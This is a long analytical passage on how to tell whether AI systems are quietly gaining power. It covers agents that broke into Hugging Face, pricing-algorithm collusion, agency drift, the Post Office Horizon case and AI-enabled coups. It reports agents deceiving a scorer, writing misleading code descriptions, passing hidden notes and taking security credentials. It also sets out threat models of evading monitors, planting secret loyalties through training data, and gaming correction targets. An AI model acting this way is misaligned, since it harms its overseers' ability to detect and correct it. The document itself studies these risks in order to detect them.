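She doubts that this was because they were unable to be discreet. The agents made elaborate plans to deceive an automated scorer because they had read about one. If they had read that people would check their work, she thinks they would probably have put as much effort into deceiving people. One agent did write a misleading description of a harmful change it proposed to Hugging Face's code, when it expected somebody to review it. This is evidence that the agents could take human readers into account, although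 writing one short misleading description is much easier than hiding a large operation for months.

Cotra is most worried about agents that keep running inside an AI company without anyone having started them. She thought it quite likely that agents would be able to do this within six months unless security improved dramatically. They might then interfere with the AI models that staff use to investigate incidents. If such a model left out something important, she argues, people would probably blame its usual sloppiness. Her team's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol makes this believable, though it isn't evidence of deliberate mistakes. The model made many mistakes, and the team had no reliable way to tell whether any were deliberate.

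The events of July also give some grounds for confidence. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first broke in, without knowing who was behind them. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in about a day after the alert of 19 July, and four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. Making that connection required a few matching details from records that separate organisations had kept, and neither company needed to read the agents' reasoning. To stay unidentified, the agents would have had to deal with the records at Hugging Face and Organization 1 as well as at OpenAI.

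Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI understood what they had done. Staff had seen signs of it in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The final identification also depended on luck, because later agents set off an alarm over something else and the stolen credentials were still in the account at Organization 1.

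Detection did not end most of the attack either. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The attack had already lost most of its participants by the time Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

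OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI models read the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made this judgement already knowing the outcome, and such monitoring will work less well if later agents stop writing down their plans. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This might not have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders had found an explanation that seemed to satisfy them.

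Cotra accepts that slower AI development would give people more chances to notice hidden agents, but she doesn't think it's obvious that they would notice. The July evidence against her doubt is strongest where agents harm somebody outside the company that runs them, because the victim has its own records and a reason to investigate. Agents that stayed inside one company would create no such victim. The ROME case suggests that a firewall and training logs can provide similar protection within a single organisation, as long as the agents can't alter both. OpenAI may have come close to losing that protection on 19 July, when agents obtained some of its security tool's credentials less than three hours after the tool raised the alarm.

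## Markets: when prices and ownership shift without an agreement

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI system in a market could gain a great deal without breaking into anything. Companies normally try to win customers, buy assets and sign contracts, and one that succeeds doesn't have to explain how. When the parts supplier in the invented case takes a fifth of the market, its competitors may complain, but nobody has to establish whether the gain came from its managers, its costs or its pricing system.

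Prices are hard to trace to a cause because many decisions affect each one. The price of a spare part depends on what the supplier pays for steel, what its rivals charge and how many customers need the part that week. Anyone who sees the price rise can usually find an ordinary reason, which may be true but explain only part of the rise.

In markets, an AI system would gain power in the form of assets it can direct, contracts that commit other people to deal with it, computing capacity it can use, and customers who can't easily leave. Outsiders can see only some of this. Shop prices are public, and in the United States an investor must disclose a holding of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. But the law doesn't let an AI system own shares, so the disclosure would name a person or a company, not the software that chose the investment. Most supply contracts and leases of computing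 capacity are private. Customers may not discover how dependent they are until they try to leave. They can also become dependent on a system that never tried to attract them, which would be emergent disempowerment. Outsiders often can't tell whether software sets a company's prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, note that such information is rarely available.

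### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss within fifteen minutes. Shares in the consultancy Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back. No news could explain the crash. Regulators had nearly complete trading records, but people still disagreed about the cause ten years later.

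Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), the staff blamed an unsettled market and one very large sale. The fund company Waddell & Reed had used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of US shares. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other traders did. This was an ordinary cause because the program was following its instructions.

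In April 2015 US authorities identified another possible cause of the crash. The CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept moving them so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. The CFTC alleged that the program contributed to the crash by putting almost $200 million of selling pressure on the market for more than two hours beforehand.

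The 2010 investigators could have found these orders. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, said in a report carried by Treasury & Risk (2015) that they had the exchange's entire order book, the record of all offers to buy and sell. He said they didn't look for spoofing because they weren't thinking about it. The exchange had also sent Sarao a message on the day of the crash, reminding him that orders must be genuine. Investigators who don't consider an AI cause could overlook it in the same way, even when they have the evidence.

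Finding Sarao's orders did not show that they caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues used trading data from 34 days to estimate how much orders like his moved the price. A typical set of these orders would have lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the next few seconds, while the market fell about 500 basis points. This is strong evidence that the orders did not directly cause the crash, although an estimate drawn mostly from normal days might understate their effect on a market that was already close to breaking down. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an indirect route, in which other programs detected the imbalance in orders and drove ordinary traders away.

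They also simulated a market. When each move had a 70% chance of coming from an ordinary trader and otherwise came from a high-frequency trader, 11% of runs ended in a crash. Adding selling pressure like Waddell & Reed's raised this to 22%. But when the ordinary traders' chance fell to 10%, 80% of runs crashed even without the extra selling. So the large sale could have set off the crash while the shortage of ordinary traders did more to make one possible. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across exchanges was also a cause.

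According to Fortune (2016), the British judge who approved Sarao's extradition in 2016 wrote that nobody could blame him "wholly or mostly" for the crash. That November, according to the CFTC, Sarao admitted that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A judge sentenced him to a year's home detention in January 2020, and BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* described his role in the crash as still much debated. His admission established that he had broken the law that day, but not whether the crash would have happened without him. Investigators who found an AI agent breaking trading rules on the day of a crash would face the same two questions, and could easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

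### High prices that nobody ordered

Several pricing programs can also keep prices high together without anyone telling them to. Economists compare such prices with the competitive price, at which no firm could earn more that day by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would charge. A price above the competitive level is called supracompetitive.

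The best-known demonstration, now partly of historical interest, is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two competing firms that set prices by Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have produced good results. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, but their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices for a while before both gradually returned to the high price.

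The programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about 19 months if they set one price a minute. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Economists now dispute the role of punishment as well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices, then switched off learning and tested how the trained programs responded to price cuts. They concluded that prices stayed high because the programs never tried price cuts that would have been profitable, not because punishment made those cuts unprofitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a simpler cause of high prices, in which software estimates demand from a faulty model and picks the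 price that looks best. If the model ignores competitors, for instance, the software may underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away, and this mistake can keep prices high.

Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told AI agents to maximise a firm's long-term profit over 300 rounds, without suggesting that they cooperate or avoid price wars. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the instructions only repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also reset some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning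 with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, which is good evidence that this concern helped keep prices high. They later found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

How a company sets up its pricing agent can affect prices as much as the model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Agents that set a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the reason for high prices.

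In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four agents in each market and compared small, cheap models from four developers. Each combination was run 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. Where all four agents used the same model, Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A regulator looking only at profits would have seen nothing wrong in the GPT markets, even though customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

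Real companies may use different models, but this doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents care less than others about future profits. In Lee's experiment, however, mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt the software because its market was already changing, so they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from local conditions. In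 the working-paper version, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where stations had competitors. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had raised margins simply by better estimating what drivers would pay, stations with no competitors should have gained too. The pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, but the study can't show what any particular program did.

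These programs didn't need goals of their own to raise prices. The language models were following instructions to make money for a firm. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that AI systems seek power in markets, but much better evidence that software can change a market in ways its users didn't plan, and that outsiders might see only the prices.

### Parallel prices and agreements

Antitrust law is a poor tool for finding out why prices rose, because liability mainly depends on whether competitors agreed to raise them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, even if it keeps prices high. The algorithmic pricing cases that have reached US courts involved alleged agreements between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement.

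Two petrol stations on the same road can match each other's prices without an agreement, by reading the signs. US courts therefore look for "plus factors", evidence beyond the matching prices that points to an agreement rather than independent decisions. Examples include secret meetings, exchanges of confidential price plans, and decisions that would make business sense for a firm only if it knew its rivals would do the same. Matching prices alone have a likelihood ratio not far from 1, because firms that watch each other would often match prices anyway. The likelihood ratio is much higher for a record of a meeting about prices.

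These factors are less useful when the suspects are AI agents. Pricing agents don't need to meet, and each can have a sensible reason to keep its price high on its own, such as to avoid a price war. A message between two firms' agents would be better evidence, but investigators might not know where to look. For example, OpenAI's agents left one another notes in a service meant for storing software packages. It is also unclear whether a court would treat such a message as an agreement between the firms. Lawyers could defend the firms by showing that there was no agreement, but that would not explain the price.

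### A worked screen

The statistical screens that pick out markets for investigation compare prices with a competitive baseline, an estimate of what prices would be if firms were competing normally. The baseline can come from the same market in an earlier period, a similar market elsewhere or an economic model.

Lee's simulated market provides a simple model. Each of its four firms has a cost of 1.00 per unit, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Suppose that the average price normally varies around 1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure), and that a regulator investigates if it goes more than three standard deviations above the baseline, to 1.45. One week the price jumps to 1.69 and stays there. The rise, as a share of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price, is

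(1.69 − 1.33) / (2.05 − 1.33) = 0.50.

The price is nine standard deviations above the baseline, so ordinary weekly variation is a very poor explanation. But the baseline may have moved. If every firm's cost had risen to about 1.36, then 1.69 would be the new competitive price.

| Situation | Cost per unit | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Weaker competition, same costs | 1.00 | 1.69 | 0.16 |
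| Normal competition, higher costs | 1.36 | 1.69 | 0.08 |

*Calculated from Lee's market model.*

The public price is the same in the last two rows, so the regulator needs the firms' cost records to tell them apart. It also needs to know how many firms are still competing. If two of the four had closed, the competitive price would have risen to about 1.47, high enough to trigger an investigation even without misconduct.

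Suppose the regulator finds that costs and the number of firms haven't changed. It has detected a real break from competition, but many things could have caused it. The firms' managers might have secretly agreed on the price, language models might have been following instructions to maximise profit, or the firms might all have bought software with the same faulty demand model. Or an AI system might have been raising money for a purpose of its own. Any of these could produce a price of 1.69, so the regulator can learn almost nothing about any system's intent from the price and would need other evidence.

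The break also doesn't identify the system responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents started and settled at the highest prices, but DeepSeek agents took the largest share of the extra profit by charging slightly less. An investigator who assumed that whoever gained most had caused the rise would have suspected the wrong firm. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed audit that regulators could run on the data that pricing algorithms collect. The audit could help them identify the system responsible, if the suspected system couldn't alter the data.

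A screen for high prices would miss the invented parts supplier, because it gained customers by charging less. In Lee's model, if one firm cuts its price from 1.33 to 1.10 and the others don't respond, its share of sales rises from 25% to about 46% and the average price falls. If the supplier's cost had dropped to about 0.64, 1.10 would have been its most profitable price, and the analysts who attributed its growth to lower costs would be right. If its cost was still 1.00, it gave up almost half its profit to gain those customers. Companies sometimes do this deliberately, so investigators would still have to find out whether the supplier's managers had told the pricing system to do it.

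## Institutional drift: when an agency changes course and nobody decided it

A supplier that takes a fifth of a market has competitors who want to know how it did so, but the licensing agency in the invented case has no competitors. Its officials stopped rereading the AI system's assessments because the agency was short-staffed, and nobody announced a new policy. If the agency's decisions then start to change, people have a familiar explanation, which is that government offices often stray from their instructions.

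Political scientists call it bureaucratic drift when officials' decisions move away from what legislators intended in passing a law. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why legislators may be unable to reverse the drift even if they can see exactly what the agency has done.

### Why drift is hard to reverse

In their model, a new US law needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, who each want something different. As an invented example, suppose a pollution rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10. The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and they settle on 5. The agency then enforces 7. The House and Senate want to go back to 5, but the president prefers 7 and vetoes the change. If the agency instead enforces 10, all three want a milder rule, but the president will reject anything below 6,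 including the original 5, because it is further from 8 than 10 is.

The model leaves out Congress's power to override a veto and covers only one round of the dispute. But McCubbins and colleagues think something similar happened in the 1970s, when courts decided that air pollution law required regulators to stop clean areas from becoming much dirtier. Legislators had arguably not expected this, and they could not agree with the president on any substantial change to the law.

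The agency in the model chooses its policy deliberately, but legislators' ability to undo that policy depends only on where it has ended up. A policy that moved because officials accepted thousands of AI drafts would be just as hard to move back.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that legislators do better to prevent drift, with procedures that make an agency act slowly and in public. An agency may have to announce a rule it is considering, invite comments and justify its choice with evidence, which gives politicians time to object. These procedures cover only new rules, so they would give no warning if the licensing agency kept the same rules but applied them a little more strictly each month.

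### Alarms that nobody sets off

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators go looking for misconduct at an agency, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for people to complain. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins points out that fire alarms appeal to politicians because they take less time, show which problems voters care about, and let whoever responds take the credit. He adds that research has found fire alarms to be the most common kind of congressional oversight.

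Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from the people harmed, works only if they can tell that somebody harmed them. An applicant who is refused a licence knows about the refusal, but has no way of knowing that the same application would have succeeded two years earlier. Someone who doesn't apply because they heard it was hopeless has no refusal to complain about.

People may also be content with what is happening to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked. The study used AI models to screen 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for cases in which the chatbot might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Disempowerment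 in this sense is much narrower than a lasting loss of people's ability to steer institutions. Since a transcript seldom shows what a user values, the study mainly measured the potential for harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it.

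Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of favourable ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average only where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, and those users had often said they regretted it. An agency that relied on satisfaction surveys to find out whether its chatbot was misleading people could easily conclude that it was not.

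The exact rates are less reliable than the ratings. More than 95% of the AI model's labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". Because the rates are so low, wrongly flagged conversations could make up much of the total. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who regretted following the advice but never came back to say so. The problems became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

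### When a government needs its people less

Two members of that team had already helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes the much broader argument that AI could make whole institutions drift away from people's interests without any AI system seeking power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. It suggests that a more important reason is probably that these institutions can't run without people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police who will follow its orders, and citizens who mostly obey the law without coercion. It therefore has reasons to educate its people and keep them reasonably satisfied, even between elections.

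AI weakens a government's need for its citizens. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can fund itself by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to their citizens. If machines do the work of the police and army, there are fewer people who might refuse an order. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to understand them without asking another AI system.

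Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper and rival states are adopting it. The companies that profit could use their money to influence policy in ways that bring them more profit. Even a sensible remedy, such as state support for everyone who has lost a job to AI, might backfire by making people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. In the final step, people would no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and might struggle to meet basic needs.

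For much of this time the country could seem to be doing well. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve while elections continue. Each change would have a correct, ordinary explanation, such as a budget saving. This would be emergent disempowerment, so an investigator looking for an AI system seeking power would correctly find none, even though people were losing control.

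Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that workers displaced by machines have always found other work by arguing that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs. Another objection is that people would notice and stop the process, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same economic pressures would also act on the governments and media that people would use to stop it. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so the clearest warning might come late. The model illustrates what could happen but is not evidence that it will.

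Voting may protect people better than the argument allows. Retired people don't work and often pay less tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender could answer that their votes count because officials, judges and soldiers uphold elections, and that AI would replace those people too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is weak, because people who are losing their jobs and influence might strike, riot, stop buying things or elect a government that restricts AI, and any of these could slow the progress that is disempowering them. Automated police might suppress a riot, but only once a state has them. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the incentives point in a worrying direction, but their case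 that nothing would interrupt the process is much weaker.

### A licensing agency that refuses more applicants

The invented licensing agency illustrates how drift might look from inside. It receives 1,000 applications a month and has always approved about 70%. The AI system now drafts recommendations for 900 of them, and officials decide the other 100 without it. Officials accept 98% of the drafts and change the other 18 each month. At first the system recommends approving 70%, but this falls by a quarter of a percentage point each month and reaches 64% after two years.

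By then, 54 fewer drafts a month recommend approval. Even if all 18 of the officials' changes turned refusals into approvals, 36 people a month would be denied a licence they would once have received.

The drift would not be visible in the monthly figures at first, because it removes about two approvals a month, while chance alone often moves the total by 15 or so. Annual figures show it much more clearly. If the officials' changes cancelled out, the agency would approve about 66% of applications in the second year. With 12,000 applications a year, chance would almost never produce a fall below that rate as large as the one the drift causes. Routine "police patrol" oversight could therefore detect the drift with simple arithmetic, if anyone carried it out.

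Explaining the fall is harder. Applicants may have become less qualified, a manager may have asked for more caution, or the developer may have updated the model. Somebody might be using the system for their own ends, or the system might have a goal of its own. To test whether the applicants have changed, the agency could give the system old applications, with the results removed, and see whether it now refuses people whom officials used to approve. But the system might handle the old applications differently if it recognised them as a test. The agency could also ask officials to decide a few hundred new cases without seeing the system's drafts, although after two years of reading those drafts they may have picked up its standards.

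The drift would probably be steadier if the system had a goal of getting certain applicants refused than if it were making careless mistakes, which go in different directions and partly cancel out. But a budget target would also push decisions steadily in one direction, so steadiness is weak evidence that the system has a goal.

The system's response to a correction could reveal more. Suppose managers order the approval rate back up to 70%. If the system had only become too strict, it would approve more applicants of every kind. A system trying to keep particular companies out might instead reach 70% by approving everyone else, while asking those companies for further documents until they gave up. This would be more suspicious, although a system trained to hit measurable targets, as in Christiano's "whimper" story, might also reach 70% without achieving what the order was for.

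A capable system could also steer drift towards changes that people are unlikely to reverse. It could spread refusals among applicants who rarely complain, so that no complaints trigger "fire alarm" oversight. It could favour changes that suit at least one politician with the power to block a correction, which is enough to protect them in the model of McCubbins and colleagues. An agency that drifts by accident might arrive at such a policy, but only by chance.

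If the agency keeps only signed decisions, its files will show only that officials refused applicants for stated reasons. To see the system's part, an auditor would need the original drafts, the officials' edits, the version of the model, and a record of how long anyone spent reading. The stated reasons would help very little, since officials can usually find a respectable reason for either decision on a borderline application. A pattern across thousands of cases would be more useful. For instance, if the drafts favoured companies that used the same AI system, that would be worth investigating. It could still be innocent, because those companies might have used the system to fill in their forms, and so written them in the way it handles best.

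### Blaming the nearest person

The signature on each decision also affects who takes the blame. When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the human operator nearest to the failure, even if that person had limited control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose cases include Three Mile Island, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside. An official who signs 40 AI drafts a day is in the same position. If a newspaper exposed a bad refusal, the agency could discipline the official for failing to read the file and leave the system as it was.

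From 1999, British Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed losses that did not exist. The Post Office blamed the nearest people, the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and pursued them for the supposedly missing money. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, and that a public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

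The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Subpostmasters did raise the alarm, because they could see shortfalls in their own accounts that they knew they had not caused. But the Post Office controlled the data, and anyone who blamed the software could sound like a thief making excuses.

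555 subpostmasters overcame this by suing together. A single complaint about a shortfall sets a person's word against computer records, but hundreds of complaints justified the cost of having experts examine the software. The two sides' experts agreed about many of its faults, and the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the years in which each occurred. Computer Weekly quotes the judge as comparing the Post Office's denials to insisting that the Earth is flat. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) concedes that the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point", apart from a finding that the then-current version of Horizon was relatively robust.

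Even after the cause was established, legislation to clear those convicted came only once a television drama about the case had provoked public outrage in 2024, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

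Horizon had no goal of its own, and the Post Office mistook one ordinary cause, faulty software, for another, dishonesty. The case is still strong evidence that an institution can defend a wrong explanation for most of two decades, even when its victims know it is wrong. Applicants to the licensing agency would know much less than those victims did. But the Post Office was an unusually bad judge, because admitting that the software was at fault would have undermined its own prosecutions, so an agency with less to lose might listen sooner.

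The Post Office could have compared shortfalls before and after it installed Horizon, much as the statistician dated the rise in deaths on the neonatal ward. But the comparison might have misled it about branches that had previously used another program, Capture. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that a 2024 review found Capture was probably faulty too. Those branches' earlier accounts may already have contained false losses, so Horizon might have seemed to change very little. An agency that checks a new AI system against decisions drafted by the previous one could make the same mistake.

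## Politics: when people appear to be the ones seeking power

Blaming people is even easier in politics than at the Post Office, because politicians compete for power openly and for familiar reasons. Suppose a minister proposes that the licensing agency's AI system should decide applications without an official's signature. A trade association lobbies for the change, a newspaper supports it, and parliament approves it by 55 votes to 45. The minister wanted shorter queues, the association's members wanted quicker licences, and the newspaper's readers dislike bureaucracy. Anyone who asks why the system now decides who gets a licence will find a complete explanation that includes nothing the system did.

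These motives would be just as real if the AI system had worked to bring about the change, because a system that needed allies would do best to find people who already favored the change and help them with arguments and drafts. A sincere human motive is therefore about equally likely whether or not the system was involved. Investigators also have several people who took the final steps in public and will gladly explain why, whereas after a cyberattack they may have damage but no suspect.

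### Three ways an AI system could be involved

The system might have persuaded people openly, by recommending dropping the signature when the minister asked how to shorten the queues. If everyone knows the advice came from the system, they can discount it, as they would a contractor's advice to hire more contractors.

Or the AI might have acted through people who didn't know its aim. It could have helped write the minister's briefing, the association's letters and the newspaper's editorial, and slanted all three the same way. Nobody involved could have exposed the plan, because none of them knew about it. To find the slant, somebody would have had to compare drafts from three organisations that had no reason to share them.

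The third possibility is that a person was secretly directing the system. If the owner of the company that sells it had ordered the slant, investigators could probably discover this only from the owner's instructions or from evidence of how the company had trained the model.

### Changing values without taking over

An AI system with unusual aims might not need to hide them. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), the AI researcher Katja Grace notes that people's tastes and surface-level values change all the time. Her example is a system that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag, invent an emoji or make videos, and some people would take up the idea. She thinks this is more promising for a system too weak to take over the world than staying silent and betting on total control later. She also doubts that complete control is worth disproportionately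 more than partial control, since controlling 1% of the world might bring something like 1% of the future.

Grace concludes that AI systems that try to change human values would be much more visible than ones that lie in wait, and that such attempts might come well before any system could take over. She says she hasn't thought this through in depth. She is only partly right about visibility, because some of her own examples are discreet. A system that talks to billions of people could take a value for granted, or imply that successful people hold it, without any single conversation looking odd. People who adopted the value would then hold it sincerely, and a later poll or election would record it as theirs.

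It is also unclear whether this would be harmful, since people who come to like red stripes have lost very little. One reader of the essay replied that the harm depends largely on how demanding the value is, since a system's goal might be for people to spend all their time making stripes.

### A company head who takes over quietly

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), Alex Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how a person could secretly direct an AI. In 2027, the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has private use of a model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He persuades a few employees to give him extra access on the pretext of investigating insider threats, and has some of the monitoring switched off. Copies of the model then doctor the training data so that the company's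 next model seems to follow its published rules but really serves him.

The government sets up a committee to oversee the company, but by then the model is advising the committee. Committee members help persuade the government to merge all American AI projects into one, ostensibly to stay ahead of China, and the merger removes the company's rivals. The model's successor writes the CEO's speeches, promotes favourable stories about him and subtly sabotages his opponents. An ally of the CEO wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The CEO gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people until the president has no real power. He never needs to stage a coup, and a newspaper could explain each step by national security, popularity or ordinary ambition.

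Kastner drew heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse, and that AI could do those people's work. The AI might be openly loyal to one leader, or a small group might have the only access to the most capable systems. Or the AI might have a secret loyalty, serving one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. In Kastner's story, each model passes the loyalty on when it trains its successor, so the CEO needs to tamper with training only once.

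If an AI is secretly loyal to a CEO and nobody finds out, people may attribute the CEO's rise to his talent. If engineers do find the model working against its published rules, they may conclude that it has gone rogue, and the person who made it loyal escapes blame.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't themselves take over. These estimates are guesses. The scenario requires that developers can give models the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company is far ahead, and that its CEO wants to rule. The group admits that the first two conditions are in tension. If nobody can tell what a model's goals are, the CEO can't be sure that it is loyal to him.

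### Persuasion, rivals and leaks

Readers who discussed *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong mainly doubted that the persuasion it describes would work. One guessed that such subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of success by no more than about ten, so that if the CEO's odds of becoming dictator were 1 to 1,000, they would rise only to 1 to 100. The same reader doubted that even TikTok, with its influence over what people watch, could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Stronger manipulation, this reader argued, would be obvious to the people who were losing, and the system would then need a huge cover-up. Another reader objected that influencing large groups is a different skill from getting one particular person to do one particular thing.

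Kastner replied that the system in the story is superhuman at politics, knows what every important person wants and can coordinate its influence on all of them. Kastner added that the CEO starts out powerful and admired. The first reader largely conceded the point for a wildly superhuman system, but not for one about as good as the best human politicians.

Experiments support part of Kastner's reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked to a human or an AI without being told which, and the AI was more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought. People may also fail to notice the persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when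 a chatbot was instructed to push it, and only 18% detected any persuasion. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, detection fell below 10%.

But these studies measure average effects on ordinary participants, which the second reader had already granted. They don't show that an AI could get a particular general or judge to act against their interests. Kastner also expected messages tailored to each person's emotional triggers to be very potent, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on personalisation, and a large study in which the number of facts in an answer mattered more than personalisation did.

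Small effects could still decide a close contest. Suppose the slanted briefings in the invented case moved six of the 55 members who voted for the change. Without the briefings, the change would have failed by 49 votes to 51. If it had passed by 80 votes to 20, those six votes would not have changed the result.

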